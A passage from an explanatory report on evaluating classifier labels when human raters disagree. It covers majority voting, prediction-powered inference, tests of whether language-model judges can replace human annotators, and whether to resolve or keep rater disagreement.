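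This depends on all messages being about equally hard. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on three quarters of the messages and 10% of the time on the rest. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right only 75% of the time, and adding more raters won't raise that. Dorner and Hardt note the extreme case where every rater is always right about some items and always wrong about others, so voting has no effect. Averaging fails for the same reason, so neither method would have corrected the raters' unanimous mistake about amlodipine.

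Collecting several ratings per item is not always the best use of the money, even when raters' mistakes are independent. Dorner and Hardt study how best to use a fixed number of labels to find the better of two binary classifiers. The majority of three labels is more accurate than a single label, which widens the measured accuracy gap between the classifiers by a factor of at most 1.5. But collecting three labels per item leaves a test set only a third as large, which makes the random error in the measured gap about 1.7 times as large. They prove that one label per item is best when the budget is large enough, and they found no exception among nearly five billion smaller cases they calculated.

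The result does not apply if the evaluator wants to know a classifier's actual accuracy, or if finding new items is expensive. It also requires the reference labels to be at least as accurate on items that only the better classifier gets right as on items that only the worse one gets right. Dorner and Hardt leave open whether it holds for more than two categories, so it is only suggestive for the firm's 20 leaf categories. They still advise collecting several labels per item for a small initial sample, to see where raters disagree and improve the instructions.

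### Correcting a large cheap sample with a small expert one

Finding shared mistakes takes an expert, whose time is expensive, so the firm might pay for checks on a small random sample and use the results to correct a much larger set of lay ratings. Statisticians call one version of this prediction-powered inference. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) recommends it for outcomes that are costly to measure, when cheap predictions exist for many more cases. In the firm's study, the lay ratings take the place of the predictions. The estimate is

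expert share + λ × (lay share in the large sample − lay share in the expert's sample)

where each share is the proportion of labels accepted, and λ is a weight that the evaluator chooses.

Suppose the expert checks 200 labels and accepts 91%, while lay raters accept 76% of the same 200 and 75% of another 5,000. The expert's sample seems to have been slightly easier than average, so the estimate should come down a little. With λ at 0.27, roughly the best value for raters whose sensitivity and specificity are 0.8, the estimate falls to 90.7%.

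*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight λ, even if the cheap ratings are biased. But the choice of λ affects precision. With λ at 1, these lay ratings would add so much noise that the estimate would be less precise than one based on the expert's 200 verdicts alone.

The lay ratings save less expert time than one might hope. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can increase the effective number of expert verdicts by more than a factor of

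1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the cheap verdicts and the expert's. If lay raters make independent mistakes at the same rates, ρ² equals alpha for a pair of them. For the 90% classifier alpha is 0.17, so the factor is 1.2. The 5,000 lay ratings are worth about 40 extra expert verdicts, and the standard error falls only from 2.1 points to 1.9.

Dorner and colleagues then show that the factor can't exceed 2 if the cheap verdicts match the expert's at least half the time but no more often than the classifier is right. This limit applies, for example, when a lay rater who judges 80% of labels correctly assesses a classifier that is 90% accurate. More lay ratings don't raise the limit. The result covers both crowd workers and language models used as judges. In their tests with language-model judges, the possible gain from yes/no verdicts stayed below 2 except when strong models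 assessed a much weaker one.

Better raters can save much more expert time when the classifier is worse. If raters judged 95% of labels correctly and the classifier were 80% accurate, the factor would be 3.7. But high agreement with the expert doesn't guarantee any saving. A rater who accepts every label agrees with the expert on 90% of the labels from a 90% accurate classifier, yet saves no expert time.

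### Expert samples for trends and comparisons

Prediction-powered inference in this simple form requires the expert to check a random sample of messages. Design-based supervised learning lets the expert check some kinds of messages more often than others, and it also works for regressions, such as one testing whether label quality differs between groups of customers. The evaluator must know each message's chance of being checked, and that chance must be above zero. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which examines the risks of using language models to annotate texts, explains this as the method's main condition.

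In its simplest form, the method gives each label the value

lay verdict + (expert verdict − lay verdict) / chance of an expert check

if the expert checked it, and the lay verdict alone if not. Count "right" as 1 and "wrong" as 0. Suppose the expert checks half of the doubtful labels and 5% of the others. If a rater accepted one of the others and the expert rejects it, its value is 1 − 1/0.05, or −19. That is meaningless as a verdict on one label, but it makes up for the roughly 19 similar labels that nobody checked and that still count as 1. The average comes out right. If the expert checked only messages on which raters disagreed, unanimous mistakes would have no chance of correction and the method would fail.

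*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced the method and tested it on 18 social science tasks with labels from language models. Bias was low, and the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The method needs the complete collection of texts from the start, and it doesn't improve the labels of individual texts.

The people who check the sample may be unreliable too. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a second stage of correction. Every text has an automatic score, two human coders label a random sample, and an adjudicator decides the final labels for a random part of that sample. The method uses the adjudicator's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the automatic scores. In simulations and a test based on Wikipedia comments,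 this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the adjudicated labels, as long as the coders' labels contained useful information. The firm could use lay raters as the coders and a pharmacist as the adjudicator.

It is less clear which messages the expert should check. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates items on which a language model judge lacks information from items on which people really disagree, since further labels help only with the first kind. Lail compared ways of choosing items to label, using 3,113 sentence pairs that each had labels from 100 people. Choosing items by the judge's estimated lack of information removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for choosing by total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, and the test could not show which of the two leading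 methods was better.

All these corrections treat the expert's or adjudicator's answer as the correct one, which is hard to justify for the message about a spreadsheet formula for a car loan. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes calculating a range for accuracy instead, using disagreement between language models to estimate how many texts have no single correct label. If experts found 80% of the firm's labels clearly right, 10% clearly wrong and 10% open to dispute, the firm could report an accuracy between 80% and 90%.

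### Which claims survive low reliability

Unreliable ratings affect verdicts on single messages most. Suppose again that raters have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 and the classifier is 90% accurate. When a rater marks a label "wrong", the label is right 69% of the time, because correct labels are so much more common than incorrect ones. Replacing every rejected label would therefore do more harm than good. If a majority of five independent raters rejected a label, the chance that it was wrong would rise from 31% to 64%, which is still too low for automatic replacement. Acceptances are more reliable, since 97% of the labels that one rater accepts are right, but 90% of all labels are right anyway.

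Even very unreliable ratings can show which of two classifiers is more accurate if raters treat both classifiers' mistakes alike and the sample is large enough. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the 90% and 80% classifiers at the 5% significance level, the firm would need ratings of about 200 labels from each classifier if the ratings were perfect, and about 900 from each with these raters. The firm should also have an expert check some of each classifier's labels to see whether raters are more lenient towards one of them.

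An overall acceptance rate has to be corrected for rater error, however many ratings the firm collects. If the firm knew only that the raters' sensitivity and specificity were equal and between 0.8 and 0.9, an acceptance rate of 74% could mean a true accuracy anywhere from 80% to 90%. Having an expert check a modest random sample would narrow that range more than collecting thousands more lay ratings.

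Trends are somewhat more reliable, because a constant bias affects every month alike. If a classifier's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% over a year, the acceptance rate rises from 68% to 74%, so the firm sees an improvement but underestimates its size. This holds only if the raters' standards and the mix of messages stay the same. Suppose accuracy stays at 80%, and raters accept 80% of wrong labels on health messages but only 20% on others. If health messages grow from 10% to 30% of the total, the acceptance rate rises by more than 2 points with no improvement in the classifier. The firm can check for this by comparing months within each parent category, and it can detect changes in raters' standards by including some of last year's messages in this year's sample.

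## Comparing a language model with human raters who disagree

When raters disagree too often to give trustworthy reference labels, evaluators often report instead that a model agrees with people as much as people agree with each other. Inconsistent raters lower both figures, so the comparison avoids the ceiling that unreliable labels put on measured accuracy. If everyone's mistakes are independent, equal agreement means that the model is about as accurate as one of the raters, so if the raters are inaccurate, the model is too.

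Suppose that people and a model mark labels "right" or "wrong", that half the labels are good, and that all mistakes are independent. If each person is right with probability a and the model with probability c, then

human–human alpha = (2a − 1)²

model–human alpha = (2a − 1) × (2c − 1)

A model's alpha with human raters equals the raters' alpha with each other when the model is right as often as they are. If people are right 95% of the time, human–human alpha is 0.81, and a model has to be right 95% of the time to match it. If people are right only 60% of the time, human–human alpha is 0.04, and against those raters a model that guesses would score 0 and a perfect model only 0.20. With 100 labels, the 95% interval for such an alpha extends about 0.2 in each direction, which is barely enough precision to distinguish the perfect model from the one that guesses.

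The model's mistakes may also be correlated with those of the lay raters. A model that mislabels the message about swollen ankles the way lay raters do will agree with them more than a pharmacist would.

### Fourteen political-science tasks

The largest recent study to support the claim is *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, which repeated one text-classification task from each of 14 published political-science studies. Each task was a yes-or-no judgement about whether a text was an example of a concept such as negative campaigning. The three authors, doctoral students with training in political science, each coded 100 texts per task without practising with the codebooks or discussing difficult cases. Thirteen language models coded the same texts from the same codebooks.

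The raters' agreement varied widely between tasks. Some of the values were low because most ratings fell in one category, as with commercial issues, where raw agreement was 90%. Others were low because the raters did disagree.

| Concept | Human alpha | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 99% |
| Fiscal policy | 0.73 | 88% |
| Commercial issues | 0.37 | 90% |
| Adversary's domestic politics | 0.27 | 64% |
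| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 53% |

The researchers split the tasks into two groups of seven by human alpha. The model–human alphas below exclude Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse than the others. The raw agreement figures are averages over all 13 models.

| | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human–human alpha | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Model–human alpha | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |
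| Models' raw agreement with one coder when the other two agreed | 89% | 81% |
| The same when the other two disagreed | 66% | 65% |

In the less reliable group, the models agreed with the coders slightly more than the coders agreed with each other, but the coders' agreement with each other was only 0.28. The paper acknowledges that a trained team would probably have agreed more, so the models matched careful readers who were new to the codebooks, not trained coders. The researchers had also reconstructed the codebooks from the published articles with help from GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models.

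The last two rows of the table are more informative. If all texts were equally hard and mistakes were random, a model's agreement with one coder would hardly depend on whether the other two agreed. Two randomly drawn models also gave different answers about 8% of the time on texts where the coders were unanimous, but about 24% of the time where the coders were split. The same texts were therefore difficult for both people and models.

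The paper attributes this to ambiguity in the texts or the codebooks, but a difficult text can still have a correct answer that people and models both tend to miss. A check with five subject specialists helps separate the two explanations. The specialists coded 20 texts from each of two tasks. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on the half where the models agreed most, and 60% of the time on the half where the models agreed least. Missing knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement on those texts, although the sample was small.

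Binary tasks are also much simpler than choosing among 20 leaves. In a supplementary test with 12 categories of political violence, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original dataset's labels at alphas of 0.64 and 0.67, while the three authors averaged 0.46. This result is encouraging for finer category systems, but it comes from 100 texts with one reference label each.

### Crowd workers and a clearer codebook

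The 165 crowd workers were more like the firm's lay raters. Each coded 20 texts from one task, again half with the most agreement among models and half with the least. Average alpha with the three authors was 0.199 for crowd workers and 0.329 for models, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.03 to 0.23. The models agreed more with the authors in 11 of the 14 tasks. Both averages are low partly because the researchers chose so many contested texts, so they can't be compared with the 0.61 and 0.28 from random samples.

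On the two tasks that the specialists coded, crowd workers agreed with each other on only 60% of the texts that were easy for models and 66% of those that were hard. The specialists agreed on 93% of the easy texts, so ambiguity can't explain the crowd workers' low agreement on them. Inattention or misunderstanding of the codebook is more likely. If an evaluator had used only crowd workers as the human benchmark, most models could have met it.

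The researchers then rewrote the codebook for one task, deciding whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics. They added clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. When they recoded the same texts, their alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54–0.64 with the researchers, but two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

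Some of the authors' improvement may have come from writing the new rules or from having seen the texts before. The crowd workers' results are a cleaner test because the researchers randomly assigned them to one of the two codebooks. Alpha among them rose from 0.05 to 0.36. Their raw agreement with the authors rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be chance, since only 22 workers took part in this comparison. These results suggest that much of the original disagreement was avoidable, but they come from a single task.

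### Bounds for texts that stay ambiguous

The paper proposes reporting a range when some texts remain ambiguous under a good codebook. If 4% of the firm's messages clearly belong under "Loans and debt" and another 2% could defensibly go there or elsewhere, the category's share is between 4% and 6%. The firm could also report accuracy as a range.

Reviewers check only a random sample of messages for ambiguity. The evaluator uses their findings to correct an estimate based on disagreement among models, much as prediction-powered inference corrects lay ratings. If reviewers overlook ambiguous messages, the range will be too narrow, so the paper advises them to count a message as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out another reading.

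The range can be wide enough to overturn a finding. The researchers applied the method to a study of which countries describe climate change as a security threat in United Nations speeches, and judged 24 of 200 sampled passages ambiguous. Different defensible readings of such passages could reverse the direction of an estimated relationship. However, two standard analyses that gave every passage a single label produced much more precise results.

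### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

Some researchers have turned the comparison with human agreement into a statistical test. In one by He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, a model takes the place of one rater at a time:

1. Two separate groups of people rate the same items.
2. The evaluator calculates alpha for the first group, then replaces one person's ratings with the model's and calculates it again. The evaluator restores that person's ratings and repeats the step for everyone else in the group.
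3. The evaluator repeats these calculations on many bootstrap samples of the items.
4. The evaluator sets a margin, which is a chosen fraction of the difference in alpha between the two human groups.
5. The model passes if two one-sided tests show that average alpha with the model is neither higher nor lower than human alpha by more than the margin.

He and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini on ratings of films and of the truthfulness of political statements. They also replaced people's ratings with random ones. A pass requires both p-values to be below 0.05.

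| | Films | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random ratings | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Larger p-value, model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Larger p-value, random ratings | 0.505 | 0.092 |

The model passed on films and failed on political statements, where random ratings came closer to passing than the model did. Alpha was already near zero there, and replacing one of 43 people affects few of the pairs, so random ratings lowered it by only 0.008. The test also treats each bootstrap sample as a new observation, so if the average difference is within the margin, an evaluator can get a smaller p-value by drawing more bootstrap samples without collecting more ratings.

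Passing also means different things in the two tasks. How much someone enjoys a film has no correct answer, so matching the raters may be the goal. But the truth of a political statement does not depend on what raters think, and raters with an alpha of 0.098 are a poor standard to match.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a test that compares the model with each person directly. It needs at least three people and 50–100 items. For each person in turn, the evaluator checks, item by item, whether the model's label or that person's label matches more of the other people's labels. The evaluator then calculates the share of items on which the model did better and the share on which the person did better, counting ties towards both.

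The model beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the higher cost of human work. The evaluator repeats this for every person, corrects for running several tests, and accepts the model if it beats at least half of them. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one version of the instructions.

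A worthless rater can pass this test when most labels get the same rating. Suppose the firm's classifier is 90% accurate and three raters each judge 90% of its 200 labels correctly. A program that marks every label "right" would match the other two raters better than the excluded rater does on about 7% of labels, and worse on another 7%. With an allowance of 10 percentage points, the program would usually pass. The firm would need the version of the test that Calderon and colleagues modified for imbalanced labels.

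A test based on alpha would catch this program. Replacing one of the three raters with it leaves raw agreement at 82% but lowers alpha from 0.39 to 0.15, because the program makes the ratings even more lopsided. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, which suits crowdsourced studies because it doesn't require the same people to rate every item. The evaluator draws bootstrap samples of the items, picks at least three human ratings for each item, and replaces one with the model's. In the standard version with three ratings, the model passes if the evaluator can be 95% confident that the replacement raises disagreement, measured as 1 − alpha, by less than 10%. Unlike the test by He and colleagues, it does not penalise a model for raising agreement.

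Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the standard instructions, and in 95 with the best instructions for each. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

We can see why a minimum is needed by working out how inaccurate a model could be and still pass in a very large sample. In the table, we assume yes/no ratings, evenly split answers and independent mistakes.

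| Human alpha | Accuracy of each person | Lowest accuracy at which a model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 72% | 59% |
| 0.4 | 82% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 89% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 93% |

Passing a test of whether a model can replace human raters is much stronger evidence when agreement among the raters is high. If their alpha is below about 0.13, even random labels would pass. At an alpha of 0.2, random labels would fail, but a model only nine percentage points more accurate than guessing could still pass as a replacement for people who are right 72% of the time.

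### Items with several acceptable ratings

These tests treat each person's answer as the only one that person would accept. But someone who marks a label "wrong" may think "right" would also have been reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forced choice, where the rater selects one option, with response sets, where the rater selects every option that seems reasonable, which can include both "yes" and "no". When the instructions leave room for several answers, forced choice captures less information.

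The lost information can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong judge, which is a model that rates labels in place of people. Suppose the firm compares two judges on 100 labels. For 80 labels, only one mark is reasonable, and people give it. The other 20 are open, meaning that "right" and "wrong" are both reasonable. When people have to choose, they mark 16 of the open labels "wrong" and four "right". Judge A always marks open labels "wrong", and Judge B always marks them "right".

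| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct marks on the 80 clear labels | 72 | 78 |
| Matches with people's forced choices on the 20 open labels | 16 | 4 |
| Score with forced choice | 88% | 82% |
| Score if any reasonable mark counts | 92% | 98% |

Judge A scores better under forced choice. It makes four times as many mistakes as Judge B on clear labels, but tends to choose as people do on open ones. Judge A would be the right choice only if the firm wanted to predict which mark people would give. Judge B is better for finding bad labels.

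With response sets, a rater who selects both options whenever a label is difficult makes every judge look accurate. The firm should therefore report how many labels had more than one reasonable mark and score the judges separately on the labels that had only one.

### A blind expert check

A model can also agree with people much less than people agree with each other and still do equally good work. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained coders and five language models apply a hierarchical codebook with 72 codes to 2,560 messages from teachers to an AI platform. A message could have several codes, so the researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard index. It averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models, so the models failed by the usual comparison.

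The researchers then showed an education expert 855 pairs of code sets without saying who or what had produced them. The expert had a preference in 515 of the comparisons between a person and a model, and chose the person's codes in 51.5% of those (95% interval 47% to 56%). The expert's preferences differed between models by more than chance would explain, so the expert was not simply choosing at random.

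| Model | Share of comparisons with people in which the expert preferred the model |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% |

The human coders had completed three rounds of practice together and agreed on how to handle borderline cases. This probably raised their agreement but may not have made their codes better. In the political-science replication, the coders never discussed their coding with each other, and their agreement set a much lower benchmark. The same model could look worse than people in the first study and equal to them in the second just because the first group had talked to each other.

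Some of the human coders' shared habits seem to have been mistakes. They agreed fairly well on when to apply the code for English language skills, with a Jaccard index of 0.48. But when only one side of a comparison had applied that code, the expert endorsed 61% of the models' uses and 30% of the human coders'. The pattern reversed for a code about adapting support to students' levels, where the expert endorsed 27% of the models' uses and 86% of the human coders'.

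The results for individual codes are uncertain because half of them rest on 18 or fewer disputed cases. The study also depends on one expert, and another might have sided with the coders. Still, the study shows that a gap in agreement can exist without a clear difference in quality, at least in an expert's judgment. The firm could run a similar check by asking a pharmacist to compare the model's leaf with a lay rater's leaf, without saying which is which.

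### Agreement among models, or of a model with itself

Evaluators sometimes replace disagreeing people with several models and treat the models' agreement as a sign of accuracy. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) used models to label nearly 100,000 social media posts about the 2024 US election for hate speech, satire and three other categories. Average alpha was 0.70 for the best combinations of models and 0.62 for the best sets of crowd workers. The dataset's labels are the majority vote of three models.

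Both alphas come from groups the researchers selected, so they overstate typical agreement. The higher alpha for models doesn't mean their labels are better, because models learn from much of the same text and may share misreadings, such as taking an unfamiliar kind of joke literally.

Suppose five models each label 80% of the firm's messages correctly. If their mistakes were independent, a label that all five chose would almost certainly be right. Now suppose they all make the same mistake on 15% of messages and make independent mistakes on the rest. All five would agree on about 78% of messages, but only 81% of those labels would be correct, barely more than the 80% for a single model. In the teacher study, people assigned a code in only 63% of the cases where all five models had done so. The models' agreement does not show that they were right in the other 37%, though the blind check makes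 it hard to say who was.

Repeated answers from one model are even weaker evidence, because the model can repeat the same mistake. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small, older models score each of 300 responses three times from 0 to 100. The models gave the same score all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of responses. However, their average scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average scores of nine people, and were on average 23 and 10 points higher than the people's. The average correlation between pairs of people was 0.967, so human disagreement does not explain the gap.

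Haldar and Hockenmaier also tested whether forcing a model to be consistent makes it more accurate. They had three models judge whether summaries were faithful to the original articles. They ran each model three times with its normal random variation, then with the variation turned off so that it would always give the same answer. They measured accuracy as balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

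| Model | Alpha with itself | Balanced accuracy, one run | Majority of three runs | Variation turned off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning off the variation slightly lowered accuracy for all three models. Low self-agreement is still a useful warning, because a model that gives different answers to the same yes/no question must sometimes be wrong. In this test, the least consistent model was also the least accurate.

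Voting over repeated runs removes some random variation, but it can't correct an answer that a model gives in most runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models chose the better of two responses 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of choices differed from the model's own majority verdict. It took 11 runs for a majority vote to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. Yet the two models' majority verdicts agreed on only 76% of tasks, with a kappa of 0.51, so more runs would often have made each model's verdict more stable without bringing the two into agreement. The responses in each pair were deliberately similar in quality, which makes disagreement more likely than in ordinary use.

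### Resolving disagreement or keeping it

Some researchers treat disagreement among human raters as error and try to remove it with better instructions, a majority vote or an expert's decision. Others treat it as information about the item and keep the distribution of ratings, for example recording that 60% of people chose one label and 40% another. Omar and colleagues distinguish two purposes for collecting ratings. Most projects need one label per item to train or evaluate a model, so they look for the judgement that raters share. Other studies examine the differences between people, and forcing raters to agree would remove what the researchers want to measure.

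There is a strong case for resolving disagreement when the codebook or the facts can settle which label is right. The clearer political-science codebook removed much of the authors' disagreement. A distribution would have preserved that disagreement as if it were a real difference of opinion. A distribution can also hide an error. All three lay raters accepted "Symptoms" for the message about amlodipine, so the distribution would show complete certainty in the wrong label.

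When both readings of a message are defensible, a single label loses information about how raters disagreed. After a majority vote, a message that split raters two to one looks the same as one they all agreed on. If half of people would file the car-loan message under "Spreadsheets" and half under "Loans and debt", any model that gives one label will disagree with half of them. A model that gives each leaf a probability of 50% would describe people's views exactly, but an ordinary accuracy score would not reward it for doing so.

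Majorities can also hide differences between groups of people. Omar and colleagues point out that a model can pass their test while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters, and suggest running the test separately within each group when that matters. Calderon and colleagues propose a version of their test that accounts for minority opinions in subjective tasks.

Estimating a distribution for each message takes many raters. If people are evenly split, the share measured from three raters has a standard error of 29 percentage points, and with 25 raters it is still 10. A distribution also mixes different kinds of disagreement. A 70/30 split could mean that everyone finds both labels reasonable but most people lean towards one, or that two groups each consider the other's choice wrong. Some of the 30% may also have misread the message. Response sets can separate the first two cases, and an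 expert or a repeat rating can help find the misreadings.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* raises a different objection to averaging over conflicting labels. When several readings are defensible, the average depends on how much weight each one gets, which usually depends on who happened to do the rating. If the firm hired more accountants, the car-loan message might count more towards "Loans and debt", even though the message and the codebook were the same. The bounds avoid choosing weights but give a less precise answer.

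The firm doesn't have to choose one approach for every message. It can publish the individual ratings at no extra cost, and correct the amlodipine label because its codebook determines which label is right. For the car-loan message, it could add a rule if it needs a single leaf, for instance to send the customer to the right team. If it only wants to know what customers use the assistant for, it can count a model as correct if it chooses either leaf.
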